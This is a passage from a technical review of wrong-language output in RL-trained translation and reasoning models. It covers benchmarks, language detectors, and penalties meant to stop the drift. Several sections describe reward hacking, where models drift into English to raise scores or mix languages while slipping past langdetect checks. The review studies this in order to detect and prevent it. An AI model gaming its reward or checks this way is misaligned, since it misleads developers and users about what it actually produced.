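Only RVPO discourages English here. A Japanese output with average scores would get −0.06, well above the English one. But this depends on BLEURT giving English a low score, and RVPO wouldn't help if every reward ignored the language. Montero and colleagues also warn that RVPO may amplify errors in an unreliable reward.

Per-reward normalisation has a similar weakness. If eight translations have nearly identical BLEURT scores, dividing by their tiny spread turns meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that the noise in an update grows as the spread of a prompt's rewards shrinks.

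The experimental criticism is harder to assess. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for keeping within a length limit. Under GDPO, average accuracy fell from 25.78% to 13.41%, while 97.81% of answers kept within the limit. A version without GDPO's batch rescaling, essentially MO-GRPO, reached 38.75%, almost the same as adding the rewards before normalising them (38.99%). The batch rescaling or some detail of the implementation is therefore a more likely cause of the drop than normalising the rewards separately. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that GDPO usually matched or beat GRPO's accuracy on similar tasks.

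Their own experiments suggest that rebalancing has another limit, because a model tends to maximise the easiest reward first. In one mathematics run, a model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its accuracy temporarily fell. In another, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers were too long. Writing English may be a similarly easy way to raise a readability score, so a moderate change in the weights might not stop it.

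When Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, recommends the same approach after four variants of per-reward normalisation failed to beat a simpler baseline. These runs are weak evidence against normalisation itself, since one ran out of memory and the variants also changed other things.

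For translation, a developer could count the readability score only when the output is in the target language. A minimum BLEURT score would be a less reliable condition. A threshold of 0.60 would remove the readability reward from the published English output, but also from many of untrained Llama's translations of literary text, because their average BLEURT score was only 0.617.

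## Wrong-language output in models trained without a readability reward

Language models sometimes answer in the wrong language even when they haven't been rewarded for readable text. Before training, the Llama model in the Chinese readability experiment did so in 14.7% of its translations. Tests of released models show more broadly how common these errors are. Experiments on reasoning models, which developers often reward only for correct answers, show that a reward can change a model's language even if it doesn't score readability or translation quality.

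### How often released models use the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In 2,600 of the prompts, the user writes in the language they expect back. The other 4,500 are in English and ask for an answer in another language, which is closer to the translation experiments. For the main measure, software identifies the language of each line, and a response fails if any line is in the wrong language. The table shows the share of responses that passed.

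| Model | Prompt in the target language | English prompt, all languages | English prompt, Japanese answer | English prompt, Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 38.4% | 16.2% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
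| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 90.2% |

Llama 3 70B almost never wrote entirely in Japanese when an English prompt asked it to. Llama 3.1, which is the same size, did so more than half the time, so the difference must come mainly from training, not size. Command R+ had the best results, but GPT-4o was close behind. Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes Command R+.

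Harder prompts caused more errors. GPT-4o passed more than 97% of the time on each of two sets of fairly simple English prompts but only 82.1% on a set of complex ones. The complex prompts were also much longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they grouped prompts by length.

Models can also mix in more English when they pick words more randomly. Marchisio and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model favour its most probable words. When they tested an earlier Command R model, the share of Japanese responses free of stray English words fell from 97% with no randomness to about 75% at a temperature of 1. Whole lines in the wrong language remained rare when the prompt was in the target language. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 when they trained LLaMAX, so a benchmark run at a low temperature may underestimate how much mixed-language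 text a model produces during training.

The switches tended to happen where the model's next token was less certain. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese responses and found nine points where the model changed to English. At those points it was choosing from 3.6 possible tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that an English word appears when no Chinese word is clearly the best choice.

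### Newer models and less common languages

More recent commercial models make few errors of this kind in widely used languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports how often translations contained letters from a script that did not belong there:

| Model | Stray Latin letters | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50% | 0.04% |
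| GPT-5-Chat | 0.67% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.06% | 0.67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.07% | 2.27% |

These rates count any response with a stray character, so most of the counted responses may still have been largely in the right language. But a script check would miss a model that wrote Bulgarian instead of Russian, since both use Cyrillic.

Smaller open models also have this problem. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as persistent in recently released models and gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put Ukrainian words into a Korean answer. Ukrainian is not related to Korean, and the example shows that a model trained mostly on English does not always switch to English when it uses the wrong language.

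Error rates are much higher in languages with little training data. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini and GPT-4o Mini wrote texts in two West African languages. For Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, language-identification software confirmed the language of 89% of Gemini's texts and all of GPT-4o Mini's. For Fongbe, which has far fewer speakers, it confirmed 63% of Gemini's and 53% of GPT-4o Mini's.

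The type of text made a large difference. All of Gemini's Fongbe texts passed when the task set tight constraints, but only 12% of its dialogues did. The software most often labelled the failures English, Yoruba or French. It may have misidentified some of these texts, because it has to distinguish Fongbe from closely related languages.

Dedicated translation models have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that, before they trained it, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca used the wrong language in 17% of its translations into Swahili, compared with 7.67% over all the test directions. If the Swahili errors were spread evenly across prompts, about 77% of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one for training to reinforce. At the overall error rate, about 47% would. An average over many languages can therefore hide the languages in which a faulty reward would have the most errors to reinforce.

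### English-heavy tuning and preference training

Much of the variation between models probably comes from instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing a text. Marchisio and colleagues compared models before and after this stage on prompts in six languages: Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. Llama 2 70B's pass rate fell from 98.5% to 6.0%, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. But the Command models improved, and Command R's pass rate rose from 85.9% to 99.6%.

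Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the Llama models had learned from too many English examples. They tested this by tuning the base version of Command R in several ways. They trained each version first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning).

| Training | Prompt in the target language: every line correct | Prompt in the target language: no stray words | English prompt: every line correct |
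|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| English examples | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| English examples, then English preferences | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual examples | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual examples, then multilingual preferences | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

Tuning on English examples made the model worse at replying in the user's language, but tuning on a mixture that was 90% English nearly eliminated the problem. So a small amount of multilingual data can be enough to keep a model in the right language. The untuned model passed only 1.1% of the time on English prompts, but it passed 95.0% of the time after seeing five worked examples in the prompt, so the low score is weak evidence of how well it knows other languages.

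English tuning may not explain all of Llama's decline. On the same six languages, the English examples lowered Command R's average from 85.9% to 69.2%, and English preference tuning lowered it to 65.0%, a total fall of about 21 percentage points, compared with more than 80 for each Llama model. Meta may have tuned its models for longer or on different data, but the benchmark results don't show whether it did.

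Preference tuning made stray English words more common in both versions of the experiment, but it also made the models better at following English instructions to respond in another language. Marchisio and colleagues hypothesize that preference tuning may lower the probability of common words in its training data, including common English words, and so make rare or unseen words relatively more likely. This does not easily explain the increase in stray words, because the ones that the test counts are English.

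Later work also found that additional tuning can make a model answer in the wrong language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B often switched to another language between lines, usually English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers models trained to refuse harmful requests. In languages with little training data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered in the target language 99.7% of the time on average before refusal training in English, and 47.3% of the time afterward.

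A version trained on a balanced mixture of languages also fell, to 70.3%, so English data was only part of the cause. The 70-billion-parameter Llama stayed above 99% in every version. The larger model was more robust to this kind of training, but nobody has shown that larger models are also more robust to a reward that favours the wrong language.

### Why error rates can't identify a faulty reward

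A wrong-language answer looks the same whether it results from English-heavy examples, preference tuning, a faulty reward or something in the prompt. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) shows that adding one irrelevant foreign-language sentence to a factual question in English can be enough to cause one. When the sentence was in Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered in Hindi script, while Phi-3, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5 were more likely not to answer at all. All five models tested received identical prompts, so the differences came from the models, but the test does not show which part of their training caused them.

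Even a comparison before and after tuning can mislead. Llama 2's fall of 92.5 percentage points is larger than the change in any of the reward experiments, including the run that rewarded LLaMAX for MetricX alone, but its size doesn't show that a reward caused it. Training Command R on English examples, without any reward, made it worse at staying in the user's language. A model's final error rate combines the effects of every stage of its training, and outsiders seldom know exactly what each stage contained.

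None of these studies of released models compares two training runs that differ only in the reward, so their error rates are a baseline and not evidence of reward hacking. The baseline also varies by model and language. A 15% error rate would be alarming for GPT-4o in Chinese but an improvement for Llama 3 70B.

### Reasoning that drifts into English

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they give a final answer. Developers often train them with verifiable rewards, where software checks whether the final answer is correct. The chain of thought can be in any language as long as it leads to the right answer.

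*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) examines how this affects models given questions in other languages. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They then used GRPO to train three small models separately on each language. OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) had learned mostly from English, while Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) were more multilingual.

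The table gives the share of words in the target language's script, excluding mathematical expressions, before and after training on the GSM8K test problems. The change in accuracy is in brackets.

| Language | OLMo 2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% to 0.3% (+34.3 points) | 95.5% to 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.3% to 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 86.2% to 2.3% (+45.4) | 97.0% to 96.4% (+6.6) | 96.5% to 95.8% (+7.5) |
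| Korean | 93.7% to 14.3% (+39.9) | 90.5% to 82.4% (+14.5) | 96.7% to 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 81.7% to 1.4% (+27.2) | 94.2% to 84.1% (+16.3) | 87.2% to 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 75.8% to 0.3% (+37.8) | 82.9% to 0.3% (+17.1) | 98.8% to 99.3% (+4.9) |

The researchers call this drift Cross-lingual Collapse. OLMo 2 switched almost completely to English in every language, though its reported word shares for Chinese and Ukrainian are identical, which may be a copying error. Llama and Qwen stayed in Chinese and Japanese. In the languages with less training data, Llama switched in Ukrainian but not in Thai, and Qwen did the opposite.

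Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about steps 100 and 250 of training, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same period. In one example, the model reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the problem wrong, then reasoned in English at step 200 and got it right. The researchers attribute the switch to a feedback loop like the one in the readability experiments, except that here English solutions earn more reward because they are correct more often.

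Training on harder problems made the drift worse. After 2,000 steps on the Korean arithmetic problems alone, 94.0% of Qwen's words on the GSM8K test were Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on MATH500, a harder test, rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. On general-knowledge questions, the Korean share also fell, from 71.6% to 23.4%, but accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

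The gains in accuracy did not always depend on English. Llama improved by 16.3 points in Thai while writing mostly in Thai, nearly as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English. The researchers also repeated the Ukrainian run with less random sampling during training, which made the model less likely to produce English solutions. In one of these runs, the model wrote 81.9% of its words in Ukrainian and its accuracy rose about 10 points, from 53.8% before training to 64.2%. The run that switched to English gained about 17 points, reaching 70.9%.

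Training on Korean problems as well as Ukrainian ones didn't prevent the switch. Training on a mixture of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English did, raising the Ukrainian share to 79.6%, but accuracy was only 63.5%. Surprisingly, adding English problems helped keep the output in Ukrainian. The model may have learned to match the language of each question, which was unnecessary when every question was in the same language.

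### DeepSeek-R1's reward for staying in one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known attempt to stop this drift. Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, often mixed languages. The DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) suggest in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this may be because the underlying model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text.

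When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A model can game this measure, but it at least makes the reward depend on the language used.

The DeepSeek-AI Team tested the reward's effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 steps without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. The team accepted the weaker coding performance because people prefer output in one language and find it easier to read.

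The decline was milder than the one reported in Cross-lingual Collapse. Judging by the scale of the published chart, consistency stayed at roughly 86% or above even without the reward. The two experiments used different models, tasks and languages, so the difference doesn't show that larger models are safer.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports a similar trade-off from a similar reward. The reward kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose by less than it did without the reward. Qwen's accuracy on general-knowledge questions in Korean was only half a percentage point lower with the reward (31.0% against 31.5%), but the version trained without it had not collapsed, so there was little English reasoning to give up.

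Models can also pick up language mixing by imitation, without a reward. DeepSeek made its smaller models by training existing models to imitate 800,000 examples. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, compared three of these smaller models with the ones they came from and found more mixing in all three. On a scale where 0 means a single language, the average for the 70-billion-parameter version rose from 0.07 to 0.23. The smaller models never went through reinforcement learning, but someone who saw only the finished model could easily attribute its mixing to it.

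### Whether switching helps a model reason

The drift may be useful. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason in Chinese and English and identified training with verifiable rewards as the stage that leads to mixing. Forcing a model to stay in one language lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or hurt, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

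Li and colleagues conclude that mixing is a strategic behaviour, not just a by-product of multilingual training. The gain from the classifier is good evidence that some switches help, but it also implies that the model made some harmful switches or missed some useful ones. The 5.6-point loss is harder to interpret, because blocking a model's usual way of writing could disrupt it even if a model trained from the start to use one language would do just as well.

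The other reading is that mixing is a side effect that can do harm. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which responses without mixing were more accurate on logic puzzles. This result may still be compatible with Li and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder problems, so the difficulty of the problems could explain why mixed responses were less accurate.

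Their own results suggest that the choice of language matters more than whether the model mixes languages. They made several DeepSeek models reason about logic puzzles in particular scripts. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the model had to use the language's own script and much higher with Latin or Chinese characters. For Hindi questions, switching to Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. A model that drifts from Hindi into English may therefore be moving to a language in which it reasons much better.

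That advantage may reflect a lack of practice more than a fixed limit. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), base models given questions in Greek never reasoned in Greek, and most of their reasoning was not purely English either. After training on examples whose reasoning matched the language of the question, a Qwen model reasoned in Greek for 97.98% of 5,156 Greek questions. Models from OpenAI and NVIDIA gave similar results. On a test of general ability, the NVIDIA model scored 1.7 points higher than before in Greek and 1.1 points lower in English. A model can therefore learn to reason in a less common language without losing much general ability, though these results do not show that it reasons as well in Greek as it could in English.

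The drift also doesn't always lead to English. In Feng and colleagues' translation experiments, the models began by reasoning in English and moved towards the target language. That makes some sense, because trying out phrases in Chinese can help a model translate into Chinese, whereas a model doesn't particularly need Ukrainian to solve an equation.

### A switch in the reasoning and a switch in the answer

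Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models usually gave their final answer in the user's language even when they mixed languages in their reasoning. A user who asks a question in Japanese loses little if the model does its arithmetic in English and then answers correctly in Japanese, but an English response to a request for a Japanese translation fails the request.

The change in Llama's Ukrainian reasoning also lacks one of the three signs of reward hacking, a decline in an independent measure of quality. The model's reward rose and its share of Ukrainian fell, but its accuracy on the MATH500 problems, which it had not trained on, rose from 35.6% to 47.6%. If the purpose is to solve the problem, the model got better at it. With the readability reward, by contrast, the judge's preference for the trained Llama model's translations fell as the model's scores rose.

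The distinction is less clear when people need to read the reasoning. A Ukrainian pupil who asks for help with arithmetic may want the explanation more than the answer, and an English explanation would then fail much as an English translation does. Developers and auditors also read chains of thought to check how a model reached its answer. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a compromise in which the model can reason internally in any language, then writes a short plan or explanation in the user's language.

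## Detecting a switch of language

The wrong-language rates in the translation experiments come from language-identification software, or detectors. Developers also build detectors into rewards to stop models from switching language. A detector's errors can therefore distort both the measured rates and the training.

### How detectors work

Most detectors rely on short sequences of characters. The sequence *sch* is common in German and *ção* in Portuguese, so a program that has learned how often each sequence occurs in each language can identify the language that best fits a new text. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on preparing web text in many languages, the most common detectors are simple classifiers of this kind or use fastText, which turns words and character sequences into lists of numbers and averages them before choosing a language.

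A detector usually returns a language and a probability. The probability measures confidence in the label, not the share of the text in that language. A Thai answer with many English words can still get a probability close to 1 for Thai.

Ichihara and colleagues used langdetect, a small, free program, while He and colleagues used a program called lingua. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), a comparison of detectors, describes one version of langdetect as a statistical and rule-based adaptation of a Google library. Liu and colleagues, who were working with about 100 languages, chose GlotLID, a fastText model that they describe as supporting over 1,600. *CommonLID* (2026), another comparison, lists 1,868 languages for GlotLID's third version.

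GlotLID gives a text one label. Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it struggled to identify code-switching, so they added MaskLID, which looks for segments in another language by masking parts of the text in successive rounds. Their software removes the segments that MaskLID finds and passes the rest to GlotLID. A Swahili translation with two English words copied from the source can still pass as Swahili, but the copied words no longer count towards the word-matching part of the reward.

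### Accuracy and weak points

*ConLID* (2025) reports two F1 scores for a version of GlotLID. An F1 score combines the share of a language's texts that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that language that are correct; a perfect score is 1. GlotLID scored 0.970 on 199 languages in FLORES-200, a collection of human-checked translated sentences, and 0.892 on 360 languages in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The first score may be inflated, because GlotLID's training data includes other sentences from FLORES-200. Neither test uses text like the faulty output that a model can produce during training.

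Related languages are a persistent problem for detectors. *OpenLID-v3* (2026), which describes work on this problem in another detector, says that the previous version dropped three problematic languages and merged some varieties, cutting its coverage from 201 languages to 189. A detector can also mistake a language it doesn't support for a related one it does, which *FineWeb2* calls an "out-of-model cousin" error. Both weaknesses matter because several of the switches that Liu and colleagues published were to a close relative of the target language, such as Slovak instead of Polish.

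Detectors also have trouble with languages that have little text to learn from, and wider coverage does not necessarily help. In *FineWeb2*'s comparison, GlotLID seemed to do better than an older fastText model on widely used languages but slightly worse on less common ones. He et al. warn that detection is unreliable for languages with extremely little text, so they can't guarantee that their language penalty would work for every language pair. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports that requiring the same minimum confidence for every language gave a better overall score than setting separate thresholds, but did more harm to the languages with less data.

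Short texts give a language detector little evidence. A brief Chinese headline may contain only characters that Japanese also uses, and a reply containing only a name, a price or a web address may not belong to any one language. Error rates for such texts are hard to find. Some developers allow for the problem. Google built its CLD3 detector for short segments, and some reasoning projects remove mathematical expressions before checking the language.

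### Measuring language consistency

Liu and colleagues define the language consistency rate as follows:

```
language consistency rate = outputs identified as being in the target language
                            / all test outputs
```

The share of non-target output is 1 minus this rate. For LLaMAX before training, the two figures were 92.33% and 7.67%.

Other researchers check lines or words instead of whole answers, which can change the result completely. Suppose each of ten answers has 20 lines, one of which is in English. A detector that labels whole answers may pass all ten, for a consistency rate of 100%. The share of lines in the target language is 95%. The Language Confusion Benchmark, which fails an answer for a single line in the wrong language, would give a pass rate of 0%. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same unit of text.

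### The count of Chinese outputs

In the Chinese readability experiment, Ichihara and colleagues divided the number of outputs that langdetect labelled Chinese by 851, the number of human reference translations it labelled Chinese, and subtracted the result from 1. However, their breakdown of the test set by type of text lists 997 segments (206 literary, 149 news, 531 social media and 111 speech). If both figures describe the same test set, langdetect failed to recognise 146 of the human translations (14.6%) as Chinese.

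The table shows how the choice of denominator changes the results. The counts for Llama are approximate because they come from the published percentages.

| Text | Labelled Chinese | Non-Chinese share, using 851 | Non-Chinese share, using 997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 851 | 0% | 14.6% |
| Untrained Llama | 726 | 14.7% | 27.2% |
| Llama after GRPO | 266 | 68.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama after Dr. GRPO | 249 | 70.7% | 75.0% |
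| Llama after MO-GRPO | 803 | 5.6% | 19.5% |

Llama's starting rate of 14.7% already allows for the references that langdetect missed, because its denominator is 851. Its similarity to langdetect's apparent miss rate of 14.6% therefore doesn't mean that the untrained model made no language errors.

The accuracy of that allowance depends on which outputs the researchers counted, which they don't explain. If they counted only the outputs for the 851 segments with a recognised reference, 14.7% is probably close to the true rate. If they counted all 997 outputs, 14.7% is accurate only if langdetect fails to recognise Llama's Chinese as often as it fails to recognise human Chinese. In that case, the true starting rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the rejected outputs were Chinese, to 27.2%, if none were.

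The runs with a language penalty slightly favour the first possibility. The penalty gave those models a strong incentive to write text that langdetect accepts, yet their counts reached only about 841 to 846, just short of 851. A count of all 997 outputs could have gone higher, but it might also have ended in that range if the other 146 segments were mostly names, links or symbols that langdetect would not recognise as Chinese in any translation.

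Detector errors are very unlikely to explain the switch itself. Under the same two extreme assumptions, between 63% and 73% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, an increase of at least 46 percentage points. Detector errors have more effect on estimates of how often training had a non-Chinese output to reinforce. Training sampled eight outputs per prompt. If non-Chinese outputs were spread evenly across prompts, about 72% of these groups would contain at least one at a starting rate of 14.7%, but only about 34% would at a rate of 5%.

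### Using one detector for the reward and the results

Ichihara and colleagues used langdetect both to penalise non-Chinese output and to measure how much of it remained. Liu and colleagues used GlotLID in the same two ways. This kind of training favours any text the detector accepts, so wrong-language text that it accepts by mistake can become more common without raising the measured error rate.

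This problem does not affect the main evidence for a switch, because the reward did not include langdetect when Llama's non-Chinese share reached 68.7%, or GlotLID when LLaMAX reached 92.43%. The problem casts doubt on the much lower rates in runs whose reward included a detector, such as 1.2% for Llama with GRPO and 4.44% for LLaMAX with Liu and colleagues' full reward.

The 4.44% could be too high as well as too low. Liu and colleagues list the wrong-language rate of the human references as 0.00%. If they measured this, GlotLID made essentially no errors on the references. But if they assumed it, some of the 4.44% may be correct translations that GlotLID mislabelled.

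A score that doesn't use the detector can help settle such doubts. For Liu and colleagues' models, the best is spBLEU, which compares every output with a human translation. According to GlotLID, LLaMAX's consistency in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100% during training, while spBLEU for translation into Swahili rose from 13.21 to 17.15. If wrong-language outputs had scored zero and the quality of the rest hadn't changed, a simple proportional estimate would put the new score at about 15.9. The model therefore seems to have written more real Swahili, not just more text that GlotLID accepts.

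Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare translations from before and after training. The raters preferred the trained model's output in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani to Portuguese and 51% for English to Kannada, and rated the two translations as equal in another 34% and 39%. Human readers would notice a translation in the wrong language, but they compared translations in only these two directions.

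A separate language model can act as a judge if the detector doesn't also affect its scores. Gemini 3 Flash is not an independent check on Liu and colleagues' results, because any output that GlotLID rejects gets the lowest score. Ichihara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare models without involving langdetect, and it preferred the model trained with GRPO and the language penalty to the untrained model 71.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the penalty did not merely train Llama to produce text that langdetect misclassifies, though GPT-4o-mini may be lenient about some text in other languages.

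Developers could also use a second detector for the evaluation, which is easy for Chinese but harder for small languages. *CommonLID* shows that OpenLID-v2 covers only 190 of GlotLID's 1,868 languages. FUN-LangID covers 1,351 of them, but two detectors trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### How a model can game a detector

In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models called M-Thinker to solve mathematics problems and reason in the language of the question. If langdetect finds any other language in the reasoning or the answer, the output gets the lowest reward, −1. A correct answer in the right language earns 1 point, plus up to 1 more for "cross-lingual thinking alignment". DeepSeek-V3 scores this alignment by judging how closely the reasoning matches the model's own English reasoning on the same problem.

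Langdetect found almost no errors in the five training languages (Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai). Zhang and colleagues also had people check 20 responses per language for code-switching, which gave quite different results.

| Model | Rejected by langdetect, five training languages | Code-switching found by people, five training languages | Code-switching found by people, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
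| M-Thinker-1.5B | 0.5% | 31% | 55% |
| M-Thinker-7B | 1.7% | 6% | 25% |

Across all ten test languages, people found code-switching in 29% of the smaller model's responses and 7% of the larger model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that langdetect is generally robust enough to guide training without significant reward hacking. That conclusion is reasonable for the larger model in most languages but too generous for the smaller one. Some of the mixing may have been harmless, though, such as an occasional English term. It is also unclear whether the reward made the mixing more common, because there is no count from before training.

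In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (July 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues reproduced the M-Thinker method on two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They found that the trained models often produced poor reasoning that mixed the target language with Chinese and English.

Their main example is a question in Thai about the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 is a terminating decimal. The model got the right answer, 202, but its working kept switching between Thai, Chinese and English, sometimes within a line. Langdetect returned only Thai, with a probability of 0.9999995, so the response would pass even M-Thinker's strict check. One likely reason is that very few languages use the Thai script, so Thai characters are strong evidence for Thai even when mixed with a lot of other text.

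Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to earn the alignment reward, then included enough Thai to satisfy langdetect. A comparison run supports this explanation. With a language check on the whole response but no alignment reward, the model mostly stayed in the target language. A weak language check may therefore be adequate until another part of the reward encourages exploiting it.

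They instead check each line separately. The software removes the mathematics, runs langdetect on each line that still contains words, and calculates the share of those lines that are in the target language. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus 0.1 if the share reaches a threshold. The threshold rises from 10% to 95% as the model improves, because rewarding higher consistency from the start lowered accuracy.

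The 4-billion-parameter M-Thinker model answered 36.5% of the French questions in the MMATH test correctly, but only 10.1% of its responses were both correct and at least 90% in French by the line-by-line measure. With the new method, the figures were 36.0% and 35.1%.

A model could game this check too. Every line counts equally, so 19 short lines in Thai and one very long line in English would reach the 95% threshold. Wang and colleagues looked for this and found that their model's longest lines were longer than M-Thinker's. In French, they averaged 223 tokens against M-Thinker's 145. But when DeepSeek-V3 checked the longest line of each response, it found mixed languages in only 0.7% to 1.6% of them, depending on the language. This is useful independent evidence, but it covers only one line per response, and langdetect still supplied both the language reward and the main consistency score.

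### What to watch during training

Developers need to compare the reward with a measure that training does not optimise. He and colleagues did this by plotting the reward against BLEURT for successive versions of each model. The measure should also come from a different family of metrics, since COMET rose during one of the collapses. A reward that rises slowly, or even falls, is not necessarily a bad sign. In one run with penalties for wrong-language output and unsuitable length, the reward fell while BLEURT improved.

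Developers should track the share of output in the target language separately for each translation direction, because an average can hide a weak language. They also need to know how often the detector flags correct text. If it fails to recognize 14.6% of correct Chinese text, an increase in real errors from 0.1% to 1% would raise the share of flagged outputs only from 14.7% to 15.5%. In a test of about 1,000 outputs, chance alone could cause a change of that size. Developers would remove much of this noise by first running the detector on human translations and excluding the segments it fails to recognize.

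Output length is another warning sign that is easy to check. LLaMAX's average output shrank by about half when MetricX was its only reward. A change in length can also be a sign of invented or missing content. The normal ratio of output length to source length varies by language pair, so He and colleagues calculated a range for it from example translations. Their range covered only the most common half of the ratios. That may work for choosing the best of eight candidates, but using it to detect problems would flag about half of all normal translations.

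People also need to read some of the outputs, because software finds only the faults its developers anticipated. He et al. discovered the severe wrong-language errors in their NLLB model by inspecting its translations. But reading is a poor way to find rare errors. If one output in 1,000 is in the wrong language, a person who reads 100 has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

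These checks have to continue throughout training. In He and colleagues' experiments, wrong-language output was uncommon in the early and middle stages of training and then surged, while Llama's published Japanese example had already switched to English a third of the way through. In the earlier calculation for RAFT, a developer who checked only every second round would have seen 0.1% of outputs in the wrong language at one check and 6% at the next. The outputs sampled for training are the best ones to check, because training reinforces them and the software has already generated them. Saving the model after each round lets developers go back to a version from before the surge.

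## Trials of remedies

Researchers have directly tested two remedies for the language switch, a language penalty and per-reward normalisation. Both worked on the Llama model that had mostly stopped answering in Chinese. The penalty has broader support, from three teams and several models, and it can work even when the rest of the reward is a single score.

### Three rules for penalising the wrong language

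He and colleagues call their version RAFT+. It subtracts an infinite penalty from the score of any translation that their detector identifies as being in the wrong language, or that is unusually long or short for its source. RAFT trains only on the best of eight translations, so the penalty effectively discards the faulty ones. The published algorithm doesn't specify what happens when all eight are faulty, which could matter for languages that a model seldom writes correctly.

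GRPO needs a finite penalty because it averages the rewards of the outputs in a group. Ichihara and colleagues gave an output a TRank score of 10 whenever langdetect identified it as non-Chinese. Untrained Llama averaged −2.44, so an English answer was scored as far harder to read than ordinary Chinese.

Liu and colleagues gave any translation in the wrong language a fixed reward of −25, the worst possible MetricX score. This replaces the whole reward, so when the task asks for Chinese, an excellent Korean translation earns no more than the worst possible Chinese one.

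The table compares these rules with unprotected training and with MO-GRPO, Ichihara and colleagues' form of per-reward normalisation. For the win rates, GPT-4o-mini again compared each trained model's output with the untrained model's. The spBLEU scores are for translation out of the seven test languages, while the wrong-language rates for LLaMAX cover all the test directions.

| Model and task | Training | Wrong-language output | Quality |
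|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English to Chinese | None | 14.7% | 50.0% win rate |
| Llama, English to Chinese | GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% win rate |
| Llama, English to Chinese | GRPO with penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% win rate |
| Llama, English to Chinese | MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% win rate |
| Llama, English to Chinese | MO-GRPO with penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% win rate |
| LLaMAX, many languages | None | 7.67% | 15.73 spBLEU |
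| LLaMAX, many languages | MetricX alone | 92.43% | 1.47 spBLEU |
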